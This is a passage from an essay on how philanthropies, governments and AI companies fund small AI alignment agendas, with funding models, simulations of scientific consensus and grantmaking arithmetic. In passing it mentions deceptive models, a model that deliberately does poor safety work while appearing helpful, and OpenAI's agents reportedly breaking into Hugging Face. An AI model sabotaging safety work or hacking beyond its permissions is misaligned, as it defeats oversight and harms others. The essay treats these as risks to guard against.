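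In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann also gives up hope of early international agreement on gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents write software and other designs that come with proofs. The £18 million has moved to the tools, which include a common mathematical language for describing many kinds of system, a database where AI agents can store and check proofs, and ways for people to review the agents' claims. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

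Teams that apply for the cybersecurity money have to build software whose main security properties a machine can check. According to the autumn 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, they will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system. They will get much firmer feedback than most alignment researchers do, because a proof either passes the checker or doesn't, and an attacker who breaks the software shows that the team's assumptions were wrong.

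Safeguarded AI shows that a directed programme can take a small agenda well past critical mass. Its £59 million would pay about 150 researchers for three and a half years at £110,000 a year each, though some of the money goes to other costs. Very few alignment agendas have had that many people. ARIA could also change course within weeks because it didn't need the agreement of a committee or several donors. But the sudden change left the teams that had prepared proposals without the award they were competing for.

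It is less clear whether ARIA still funds a hedge against the failure of mainstream alignment. The new programme can make power grids and computer networks harder to attack, which would help if AI systems misbehaved. But verified software doesn't give an AI system the right goals, and a proof is only as good as the specification people wrote. Ammann acknowledges that human reviewers must examine specifications and assumptions with particular care.

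She also notes a link between Safeguarded AI and mainstream alignment. A small, trusted program checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. But how much AI agents can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and she lists as an open question whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't, the leading approach and part of Safeguarded AI could fail together.

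Defenders of the change can say that ARIA acted as a careful funder should, because it found that companies would supply part of the agenda without its help and moved the money to a part they might neglect. Critics can answer that the change removed the plan's most distinctive claim, that people could use powerful AI safely by letting it act only through proofs. Dalrymple has become less hopeful about full assurance. According to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), he told *The Guardian* that it might not arrive in time, and that technical work to limit the harm was the most realistic course.

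### Institutes that take in small agendas

An early project at FAR.AI roughly followed Adam Gleave's plan to lend staff to outside researchers. Tony Wang, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with Gleave and FAR.AI engineers to train programs that beat a Go system stronger than any human player. The programs won by exploiting a weakness in that system and weren't good at Go in general.

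The result was important because many people had expected superhuman systems to have fewer such weaknesses. It only partly supports the plan, because many researchers were already studying attacks on neural networks and the game's fame made the result easy to explain. A theorist with a new definition of agency might need a mathematician to talk to more than they need an engineer. Nobody has published a count of the outside agendas that FAR.AI took up and how many became self-sustaining. Without that count, its growth since 2022 shows that funders value the institute, but is weaker evidence that it has achieved its original purpose.

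AE Studio, an American software consultancy, runs an alignment programme called "neglected approaches", which it funds partly from its own profits. One project trains a language model to process statements about itself and about others in similar ways, on the theory that a model must treat the two differently to deceive. AE Studio reported that models deceived less often in simple test scenarios after this training. Those scenarios are far from the case that worries most alignment researchers, in which a capable model deliberately hides its goals. Other groups would have to reproduce the effect in that case.

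Because AE Studio earns some of its own money, it can pursue an idea that every grantmaker has rejected. But it has little reason to stop a project that outsiders think hopeless, and its spending can fall if its consultancy loses clients. Grants make a fall in spending less likely, though they give grantmakers a say in the research. An institute has more staff than a small team, but its leaders decide which ideas those staff work on, so an agenda that loses the leaders' interest may have to move or end.

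### Comparing the forms

The programmes differ most in how many people they support, for how long, and who judges the work:

| Programme | Size | Length of support | Main feedback | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | 5 people | 3 months | One generalist mentor | Missed its target; two participants later helped start small agendas |
| AFFINE | 30 people | 1 month | Other participants and 19 mentors | Good ratings; too early for research results |
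| Alignment Project | 60 projects, £27 million | 1 to 2 years where known | AISI researchers | Too early |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mid-2024 to late 2027 | Proof checkers and attackers | Machine learning part cancelled; tools in progress |
| FAR.AI | More than $30 million secured in 2026 | While funders renew | Colleagues and engineers | Published research; no count of agendas grown |
| AE Studio | Part of a company | While the company pays | Colleagues and its own experiments | Early experiments |

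The sizes depend partly on how widely each funder spread its money. If AISI had divided its £27 million among five agendas, each would have received £5.4 million, enough for ten researchers for almost five years. On the S-shaped curve, five groups of ten could achieve much more than 60 projects with one or two people each. But AISI would have had to choose the right five, and reviewers are better at rejecting flawed proposals than at ranking good ones. Many of AISI's projects also build on a professor's existing group, so they don't need to form one.

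A compromise would be to award many small grants first and then give a few successful recipients enough to build a team. AISI does not yet offer its grantees this second stage. ARIA planned both stages for its machine learning teams but stopped before the second. FAR.AI's plan to invest more in whatever worked is a similar approach within one organisation, where staff can watch a project every week, whereas a grantmaker reads a yearly report.

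Good feedback often comes with some loss of independence. AISI offers its grantees an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with, which can save an economist from repeating a known mistake but may also pull the project towards questions AISI already finds interesting. Shimi tried to avoid this at Refine by using a generalist mentor, but he concluded that participants should have learned much earlier what others had tried. They spent much of their time with him translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment. A funder could provide feedback and preserve independence by hiring critics to look for errors while letting the team choose its questions.

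The source of the money also affects independence, though the effect is hard to see from outside. The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which mostly rely on the methods that a minority agenda would replace. OpenAI says its grant did not influence selection, because it funded more of the projects that had already passed review. That makes interference in the first round unlikely, but in later rounds AISI might avoid projects that would embarrass a donor it hopes will give again.

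On current evidence, an incubator is a poor choice for a funder who wants a particular agenda to survive. Refine and AFFINE were meant for people who did not yet have an agenda or were still looking for the right question. When MIRI's agent foundations team lost its employer in 2024, its members already had an agenda and knew which questions they wanted to work on. They needed several years of salary, colleagues, and someone else to handle the fundraising that was taking up their research time. An institute that agreed to let them choose their own questions could have provided all three.

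## Dividing the job among philanthropies, governments and AI companies

An institute like that would need funders who keep supporting research on questions they would not have chosen. This is hard for a single funder, because the staff who thought an agenda unlikely to succeed also decide, every year or two, whether to renew its grant. A second funder with its own staff and money may judge the agenda differently, and can keep funding it if the first stops.

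Philanthropies seem well suited to funding research that needs patience. In Stanford PACS's interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, says that governments have to justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders, while a foundation can support unproven research that might take decades to produce results. But she adds that Coefficient Giving has no inherent bias towards risky grants, so a foundation that is free to fund such research may still choose not to.

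### Two large funders or one twice the size

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, argued in July 2026 that two organisations of Coefficient Giving's present size would be better than one of twice that size. He expected people at AI companies to give away very large sums soon, and he wanted some of that money to build peer organisations to Coefficient Giving.

Lewars argues that when one funder supplies most of an organisation's money, a single programme officer's uncertainty about a decision can more or less determine whether the organisation survives. He says he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He considers a field too concentrated if no other funder could become a grantee's main supporter when the first walked away. Some minority agendas are probably too concentrated by that standard. For example, Arb Research names only one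 funder of brainlike-AGI safety.

Lewars also worries about the funder's own blind spots. A large organisation can try to hedge internally, but he thinks several able people hedge better in separate organisations than in one office. Smaller funders tend to follow the largest one's assessments, so its mistakes spread. Its collapse would also hurt everyone who depends on it, as happened in 2022 when the FTX Foundation, built on a cryptocurrency fortune, failed. One organisation is also unlikely to be good at making both $100 million grants and the $100,000 grants that minority agendas usually need, because the two sizes require different speeds, checks and tolerance for risk.

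Lewars acknowledges that new foundations have drawbacks. Senior grantmakers are scarce, so new foundations would probably hire them away from existing ones, and staff who share the views of those already in the field add little independent judgement. Early grants would probably be worse, running several organisations costs more than running one, and two funders sometimes pay a group for the same thing. Lewars says donors can avoid some of these problems by enlarging existing mid-sized funds. He also thinks there are plenty of capable people outside the usual circles, including some of the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs.

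That last point applies much better to global health, where Lewars manages a small fund, than to alignment. Someone who has run malaria programmes can assess another one, but would need years to learn to judge a theory of agency. The shortage of staff is therefore a stronger objection in alignment than he allows. Lewars also has an interest in the outcome, since his firm, Ultra Philanthropy, is likely to gain clients when donors make their own plans. He discloses this and tells readers to discount his argument.

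In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving writes that other funders can correct its blind spots. For example, it says it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI was making technical safety research more productive, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been making some grants based on that view.

However, Coefficient Giving also offers to advise the new funders. Its partnerships team works with more than 20 individual donors to AI safety, and Tuna says that in 2025 the organisation directed over $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than herself and Moskovitz. A donor who follows Coefficient Giving's recommendations adds money but not a second opinion. A research team with three donors may therefore still depend on one person's judgement, which it can check by asking each donor who advised them.

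### Matching

According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. This creates an implicit match, because each dollar from someone else lets the grantee accept about one more from Good Ventures. If a grantee will take at most a share c of its budget from one funder, each outside dollar lets it accept up to c/(1 − c) dollars from that funder, which is $1 if the limit is a half and 50 cents if it is a third. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

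A limit on Good Ventures' share of a team's budget also makes losing another donor worse. Suppose a team gets $300,000 from a private donor and, under a limit of one half, another $300,000 from Good Ventures. If the private donor leaves, Good Ventures can give nothing, so the team loses its whole budget unless the rule is dropped. A team with no outside donor can't start.

A limit of this kind makes most sense for policy groups, since politicians care who pays for the advice they get. Coefficient Giving's examples are right-of-centre groups that benefit from right-of-centre funders and European groups that benefit from European ones. A proof is equally valid whoever paid for it, so a three-person theory team has less reason to refuse money, though it still has reason to look for a second funder who would continue if the first stopped.

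### When the most optimistic funder decides

Lewars suggests that the most worrying objection to his plan may be the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning people, each of whom can take an action that affects all the others. They show that if each person follows their own judgement, someone will act more often than is best. The person who acts will tend to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

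Because a project needs only one backer, having more funders can raise the chance that a harmful project is funded. Suppose a project would do harm, for example by publishing a technique that also makes dangerous systems easier to build, and each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

The same arithmetic is also the best argument for having several funders. Suppose that a sound but unpopular agenda has a 30% chance of persuading any one funder. These figures are invented, and the last two columns show what would happen if a majority of the funders had to agree:

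| Funders | Harmful project funded, one backer enough | Sound agenda funded, one backer enough | Harmful project funded, majority needed | Sound agenda funded, majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 3% | 22% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 1% | 16% |
| 15 | 79% | over 99% | under 0.1% | 5% |

A majority vote nearly eliminates the harmful project, but it also leaves the unpopular agenda worse off than a single funder would. Funders who want to keep that agenda as a hedge therefore shouldn't put it to a majority vote.

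Going from one funder to five raises the harmful project's chance of being funded by 31 percentage points and the sound agenda's by 53. If such proposals are equally common, the extra funders do more good than harm unless the damage from a harmful project is more than 1.7 times the benefit of a sound one. Most failed alignment research only wastes money and time, so the curse is a weak objection to funding most of it, but a serious one to funding projects that could make AI systems more capable or help people get around safeguards. Funders could agree to consult each other on those projects and act alone on the rest.

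The unilateralist's curse also depends on funders ignoring the evidence in each other's refusals. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through this with people whose impressions are right 75% of the time. If a funder starts from even odds and likes a project, the project has a 75% chance of being sound. That chance falls to 25% if two equally reliable funders have already looked and declined, and to about 4% if four have.

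A funder who reasons this way will rarely back an unpopular agenda, and rightly so if the other funders examined it. But their refusals may be much weaker evidence than they seem. If both funders who declined relied on the same adviser, their refusals count as one, and the chance is 50%. If neither opened the application, the chance stays at 75%. A funder should therefore find out who has looked at an agenda and what they objected to before rescuing it.

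Funders also do better by conferring than by deciding separately. In the essay's example of 15 people who can't confer, each should act on a favourable impression only about 15% of the time. By its formulas, a harmful project then still goes ahead 43% of the time, against 99% if everyone follows their impression. Lewars likewise thinks that a handful of professional funders who compare notes would hardly be unilateralists, while a lone funder has no peer to point out its mistakes.

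There is also some doubt about how often the curse matters in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their advice to conform.

### The S-process: several judges for one fortune

A single donor can get some of the benefit of several funders by letting several people spend the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this for Jaan Tallinn and a few others through the S-process (short for "simulation process").

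According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), each evaluator gives every application they assess a marginal value function, estimating how useful the next dollar would be at each level of funding. An algorithm then cycles through the evaluators, giving a small amount on each turn to the application where that evaluator values the next dollar most, until the money runs out. The evaluators discuss the results and revise their numbers. Donors specify in a similar way how much they want to defer to each evaluator, and they can adjust the final amounts.

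To see what this does for a small agenda, suppose that a donor trusts three evaluators equally and gives each $200,000 to place. Evaluators A and B agree with each other, but C does not:

| Applicant | A and B: value of first dollar | A and B: value reaches zero at | C: value of first dollar | C: value reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability laboratory | 10 | $400,000 | 4 | $400,000 |
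| Testing group | 5 | $200,000 | 0 | – |
| Small theory team | 0 | – | 10 | $400,000 |

A and B fund the laboratory first. Once it has $200,000, they value the next dollar there at 5, the same as the first dollar for the testing group, so they split the rest of their money between the two. They end up giving the laboratory $300,000 and the testing group $100,000, at which point they value the next dollar to either at 2.5. C gives all of its $200,000 to the theory team, because C values even the last dollar there at 5 and never values a dollar to the laboratory above 4.

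In a majority vote, the theory team would have received nothing. Under the S-process, it gets a third of the money because one of the three evaluators strongly believes in it. The fund says the process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over those that every evaluator is excited to fund. If the donor trusted C less and gave C only $60,000 to place, the team would get $60,000.

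The 2023 results suggest that small agendas benefit. Timaeus, which works on developmental interpretability, received $426,000. Orthogonal, which Tamsin Leake founded after Refine, was due about $713,000 from an early grant and from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme with different evaluators. The S-process recommended nothing for Orthogonal, but this may not have been a rejection, because the fund set its amounts after Lightspeed's to avoid overfunding anyone. Tallinn was the largest donor to both programmes, so two separate groups judged where his money should go.

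According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the round had a main track with six evaluators and separate tracks on fairness and freedom with three evaluators each. Each application received the sum of the amounts the three tracks recommended.

The S-process can therefore hedge a donor's judgement, but only to the extent that the donor picks evaluators who disagree with them and with one another. It also needs evaluators with time to read applications. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for the fund four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) that more than 200 remained in the 2026 round after an initial filter. The fund expects evaluators to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application, so they will mostly rely on reputation. Mowshowitz spent longer and still felt short of time. By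 comparison, Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI alone.

### How Lightcone Commons changes it

Lightcone Commons, founded by Habryka, adapts the S-process for anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Each donor and evaluator submits a funding order, the sequence in which they would spend money if they were the only funder. Evaluators don't have to read every application, so they can keep to subjects they know. Donors can follow any mix of evaluators, bring their own, or choose projects themselves.

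When two donors want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $10 million and the other $5 million, and both would give a popular laboratory $150,000. The larger donor pays $100,000 and the smaller $50,000. Acting separately, they might have paid the laboratory $300,000 between them. Sharing the cost avoids the duplicated grants that Lewars worries about. It also leaves the smaller donor with $100,000 more for a theory team that only they believe in, although they must fund that team by themselves.

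No donor or evaluator on the platform can veto another's grant. The platform therefore accepts the unilateralist's curse to get more variety, and relies on shared evaluations and recorded debates to warn people off bad projects. It gives matching pledges no special treatment, leaving evaluators to judge whether a pledge makes a grant more worthwhile. That seems wise when the same person can fund both sides of a match. Moskovitz funds Good Ventures and has tentatively promised money to the platform, so a match between the two would add no independent donor.

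The independence of the platform's judgement depends partly on Habryka, who personally selects any evaluator a donor doesn't bring. Evaluators also have some reason to hold views that donors like, because they earn 2% of the money that goes through them. Even an unusual panel can still include people who doubt a minority agenda. Two of the seven evaluators Habryka named for the first round, Soares and Yudkowsky, had lost hope in agent foundations at MIRI.

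The platform could also help fund researchers between grants. A donor can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants, and if the next round supports the same project, money from that round first repays the budget. A $10,000 advance would keep a researcher working while the evaluators decide. Habryka said these grants would be limited at first.

### Funders who could lose their money together

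Funders with different opinions may still run out of money at the same time. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the next wave of safety funding depended on the stock market listings of two AI companies. Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, was running on a $36 million grant and had just helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Money for independent checks on AI companies could therefore depend on those companies' share prices.

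Anthropic has since listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety, let alone to small agendas.

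Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If two funders each had a 10% chance of losing their money, a team supported by both would have a 1% chance of losing both funders if the causes were unrelated, but closer to a 10% chance if both fortunes depended on the same shares.

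Another comment on Chen's questions suggests that this might not matter, because safety funding would be worth less after a crash. That is plausible for work on the next few generations of models but seems wrong for a slow agenda. A crash would probably delay powerful AI and so give agent foundations the time its critics said it lacked, just as its funders ran out of money. The same could happen if the leading approach to alignment failed publicly and investors sold their shares. A donor could prevent the funding shortfall by selling some shares now and setting the money aside. Funding three researchers for five years would cost £1.65 million at £110,000 each per year.

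Government funding depends less on AI share prices, though a crash that damaged the wider economy would reduce tax revenue too. Governments also stop funding work, but for different reasons than donors do. The UK AI Security Institute promised a second round of the Alignment Project and then told applicants to expect none that year, and ARIA dropped part of Safeguarded AI when its view of the field changed. A team funded by both a government and a donor is therefore less likely to lose all its money at once than a team with two donors who hold the same shares. Public money may help most through ordinary university posts, which kept neural network researchers employed while their subject was out of fashion.

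### What AI companies can offer

AI companies have unreleased models and very large amounts of computing power, which other funders can't easily buy. An agenda that studies how large models form goals may need both. In a 2023 statement on AI safety, Anthropic described a "portfolio approach" to research. It did not know whether alignment would be easy, hard or practically impossible, so it planned work that would be useful in each case. If the problem proved unsolvable, the company's task would be to gather evidence of this and warn others.

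That hedged against misjudging how hard the problem was, but much less against misjudging which kind of AI system matters. Most of the research directions it listed, such as interpretability, scalable oversight and tests for dangerous behaviour, involved large models like the company's own. As with the Alzheimer's drugs, several methods can fail together when they rely on the same evidence.

OpenAI now distinguishes more explicitly between inside and outside work. In February 2026, it said that developers like itself were uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, it wanted outside teams to explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmab". This fairly describes why companies are poorly suited to most minority agendas.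 They can recoup what they spend on a method that improves today's model, but a fallback for a failure that hasn't happened gives them nothing to sell and may even make the product worse, as a Scientist AI probably would.

Companies have also pooled money with philanthropies. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started in late 2023 with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. Its aims include independent, standardised evaluations of models' capabilities and safety. Evaluations help people notice when a favoured approach is failing, but they don't supply a replacement. The institute that managed the fund announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, so the fund needed a new manager within two years despite its wealthy backers.

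Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund could greatly increase the funding available. The company plans to give it 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, it would give away $3.75 billion, more than six times what the funders in Manifund's list gave to AI safety in 2025. But if Anthropic's managers choose the grants, a team whose premise is that Anthropic's methods will fail can't be sure of a fair hearing, however well-intentioned the managers are, and might censor itself even if it got one.

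There is still a case for keeping some minority research inside companies. Company researchers are likely to be the first to see a method stop working on a new model, and they can put an alternative into training without persuading another organisation. A fallback designed by outsiders who don't know how companies train models may be unusable when it is needed. A reasonable division would have a company supply models, computing power and an engineer to answer questions, while someone else pays the salaries and decides whether to renew the funding. The agreement should specify what happens if the results embarrass the company, since it can easily withdraw access.

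### Whether AI labour makes small agendas cheaper

Companies also sell AI agents that can do part of a researcher's job. If these agents let three people do the work of fifteen, many minority agendas could reach a workable size without hiring. On the S-shaped curve, an agenda that needs 40 people for full effect reaches 1.6% of its ceiling with three people and 32% with the equivalent of fifteen.

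The gain will probably differ between agendas. An AI agent can work for hours on lowering a model's rate of deception in a test, because each attempt gets a score. A team trying to define what an agent is has no such score to guide the AI's work. If AI agents made theorists only 20% more productive, three theorists would do the work of 3.6 people and reach 2.3% of the ceiling. Two agendas that looked equally promising would then differ in output by a factor of fourteen, and a funder who judged them by recent output would cut the theorists, even though their idea was as likely to be right as before.

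AI labour also changes the leading agenda. If iterative alignment has 500 people and k is 0.001, it has reached 39% of its ceiling. If each person did the work of five, it would reach 92%, and the next hire, also doing the work of five, would add about a third less than a hire does now. More labour can't raise the ceiling, however. Cheap AI labour therefore makes the leading agenda more likely to reach its full potential, and a larger share of the remaining risk then lies in its assumptions. This strengthens the case for hedging but makes the usual small hedge look less productive.

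Mathematics falls in between. Agents can search for proofs and a computer can check them, so a theory team with well-stated conjectures may gain a lot. But somebody still has to decide whether a theorem applies to real AI systems, and if only three people work on an agenda, they may be the only ones who can. If the agents prove fifty theorems in a month, reading them could take all the time the team saved.

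If every agenda uses AI agents from the same two or three companies, research groups with different theories would share a source of error. A model that tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw, or that deliberately does poor safety work while appearing helpful, could weaken both the favoured agenda and the agendas funded as a hedge against its failure. The damage would be greatest for agendas meant to protect against such models. A funder can reduce this risk by paying some teams to work without agents, or to use them only where a person or a proof checker can verify the result.

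Before assuming that AI agents have made a small agenda cheaper, a grantmaker can ask the team for one result from the past six months that agents helped produce and an outsider checked. A team with several such results may need fewer people than it did a year ago. If a team has none, its budget should probably still be based on what three people can do without agents.

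## Deciding how long to pay and when to stop

After setting a team's budget, a grantmaker still has to decide how many years to fund it. If the money stops too soon, the team breaks up before anyone can tell whether its idea works. If it never stops, capable people may spend their careers on an agenda despite the evidence against it. The aim is transient diversity, in which researchers pursue several approaches long enough to gather the evidence needed to choose between them, and the field then converges.

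### How a group settles on the wrong option

In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors had two explanations for stomach ulcers, bacteria and excess acid. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that earlier sightings came from contamination. His stain shows the relevant bacterium poorly, but the study was large and careful, and most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in a human stomach 25 years later, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers. During those 25 years, few people collected the evidence that would have exposed the mistake, because only those who still believed the bacterial explanation had a reason to look.

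Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated groups that can get stuck in this way. Each scientist chooses between an old treatment, known to work 50% of the time, and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The scientists know only that the new treatment's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%, and each starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment. In each round, they try whichever treatment looks better 1,000 times, then update their confidence by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. They learn nothing from the old treatment because they already know its rate, so if everyone switches to it, the group gets no more evidence about the new one and can't correct its mistake.

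The two treatments are so similar that about 46% of batches of 1,000 trials would make the better one look worse. Suppose a scientist who is 52% confident in the new treatment gets 485 successes. About one batch in six is at least that bad. The scientist's confidence falls to 49%, and they go back to the old treatment. If three people in a fully connected group report 485 successes in the same round, everyone who was less than about 59% confident abandons the new treatment at once. In a ring, each scientist hears only from two neighbours, so the bad results reach fewer people and others continue testing. Zollman found that less connected groups took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better treatment.

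If this were true of science generally, a funder might want to keep a minority agenda away from the rest of the field. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how general it is by running the simulation at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. The ring had an advantage only when learning was difficult, meaning that the group was small, each batch of data was small, and the two options were nearly equal. With ten scientists and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared when the treatment worked 52.5% of the time. At that rate, only about 5% of batches would mislead.

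Isolation also makes research much slower. With 100 scientists and the original rates, a fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and a ring in 100%, but the connected group took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. If a round took a month, the connected group would need 20 months and the ring about 165 years.

Agent foundations has few researchers and little data, so it meets two of the three conditions. Nobody knows whether it meets the third, because nobody can measure how close its chance of success is to that of iterative alignment. The simulation also differs from alignment because its scientists know how well the old treatment works, whereas nobody knows how well the leading approach will work on much more capable systems. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that researchers can't say which real communities such simple models describe, and that this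 should lower confidence in the effect.

### Ways to keep a second option alive

Simulations of this kind have produced the same benefit by several other means, most of which a funder could not use or would not want to:

| What keeps the second option alive | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Researchers share fewer results | Everyone learns more slowly, including from good data |
| Some researchers are stubborn | They may never concede |
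| Researchers favour evidence that fits their views | Mild bias helps, but strong bias splits the field for good |
| One group ignores another's results | The group that ignores the others may keep the worse option |
| Companies keep their results secret | The companies learn from everyone, but nobody learns from them |
| A funder pays some people to test the less popular option | The funder bears the cost, and the researchers risk their careers |

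Combining two of these can be worse than using either alone. In the simulations, scientists who are both stubborn and poorly connected often fail to agree even after 10,000 rounds, so the diversity is no longer transient.

Paying people avoids most of these drawbacks, because the funded team can keep testing its option while everyone shares everything. Rosenstock and colleagues also modeled eight scientists who sometimes try the option they think is worse. The ring performed better when they did this 5% of the time, and the fully connected group performed better at 35%. So if a funder makes sure someone keeps exploring, good communication probably helps. A grant to a minority agenda should therefore pay for conferences, visits and clear writing as well as salaries, and the team should publish its failures.

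### When early gains mislead

AI tools may make fields converge faster. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated 100 research teams, each of which makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to do its research. The value of each decision depends on nine of the others, so a choice that suits one team may harm another. In each round, a team copies a more successful team, tries its own change, or consults an AI tool. For ten of the decisions, the tool recommends whatever the most successful team is currently doing.

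This uniform advice reduced the diversity of the teams' methods by 25% on average. It improved their final results only when the AI's ten decisions were largely independent of the other ten and the teams didn't rely on it too much. Otherwise it made no difference or made them worse. Teams with little expertise of their own kept a small gain, but those with more expertise often did better early in the simulation and worse at the end. A reviewer who compared the agendas after a year or two might see the early gain and stop funding a slower group just before the difference reversed.

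Advice fitted to each team's own methods worked much better and sometimes increased diversity slightly. But Fazelpour and colleagues gave that version of the tool perfect knowledge of each team's situation and of what each change would achieve, which no real tool has. They also let teams recognise bad advice immediately. A small alignment team that asks an AI about a subject it doesn't understand usually can't do that, so bad advice probably does more harm in practice than in their study. Before comparing a minority agenda with the leading one, a reviewer should ask whether the leading agenda's recent progress came from many groups adopting the same recommendation.

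### The cost of delay

Keeping two approaches going delays the moment when everyone can work on the right one. Kitcher, whose model of research methods assumed a fixed number of chemists, also built a model of rival theories that includes this cost. Exactly one of two theories is true. The field can put everyone on the more likely theory, or it can divide its researchers until one theory overcomes its known problems and the other doesn't. The symbols are:

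- q₁ is the chance that the more likely theory is true, and q₂ = 1 − q₁ is the chance that its rival is.
- u₁ is the value of having had everyone on the true theory from the start. If everyone was on the false one, the value is −u₁.
- u₂ is the value of dividing the researchers and settling the question. It is less than u₁, because some of them worked on the false theory.
- p is the chance that the true theory, given enough people, overcomes its problems and so settles the question. If it doesn't, the value is zero.

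Putting everyone on the more likely theory is worth q₁u₁ − q₂u₁ on average, which is (q₁ − q₂)u₁. Dividing them is worth q₁pu₂ + q₂pu₂, which is pu₂ because q₁ and q₂ add up to 1. The field should therefore divide its researchers only if

pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

Both theories also need enough researchers for a proper trial, so the rule doesn't justify a token grant.

Suppose q₁ is 0.7, q₂ is 0.3, p is 0.5 and u₁ is 1. Concentrating is then worth 0.40. If u₂ is 0.9, dividing is worth 0.45, so the field should divide. If u₂ is 0.6, because the answer comes later or is less useful by then, dividing is worth 0.30, so the field should concentrate. The two choices are worth the same when u₂ is 0.8.

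People who expect advanced AI soon have reasons to lower both p and u₂ in the inequality. A slow agenda has less time to overcome its problems, which reduces p, and an answer that arrives shortly before powerful systems do leaves developers little time to use it, which reduces u₂. If p is 0.2 instead of 0.5, dividing is worth 0.18 even with u₂ at 0.9, while concentrating is worth 0.40. Someone can therefore think agent foundations has a 30% chance of being right and still reasonably oppose funding it. But if they favour the leading approach less strongly, with q₁ at 0.55, concentrating is worth only 0.10, and the field should divide even on this short schedule.

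Defenders of slow agendas can reply that short timelines also make a shared mistake more costly. Kitcher assumes that being wrong together loses exactly as much as being right together gains. That may be reasonable for chemists, who can try again, but not for people who have only one chance to get a powerful AI system right. If the loss is L instead of u₁, concentrating is worth q₁u₁ − q₂L:

| Situation (q₁ = 0.7, u₁ = 1) | p | u₂ | L | Divide | Concentrate |
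|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer comes in good time | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| The answer comes late | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| There is little time to settle the question | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Little time, and a shared mistake costs twice as much | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The last row supports the defenders, but it relies on Kitcher's assumption that nothing is lost when a question stays unsettled. He reasons that the researchers are then in the same position as before, but they may be worse off if AI companies go ahead anyway. With p at 0.2, the question stays open 80% of the time, and if each such outcome loses more than 0.1, concentrating is again the better choice.

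Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for a second agenda that can settle a question in time or could persuade companies to wait, but they add little to the case for one that needs twenty years. A funder who is unsure about timelines can still support a slow agenda, since it would have time to work in futures where AI takes longer. The funder should estimate p for those futures and multiply the benefit by their probability.

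Dividing is also more attractive than the inequality suggests if developers can use the results of several agendas at once.

### Long grants that tolerate failure

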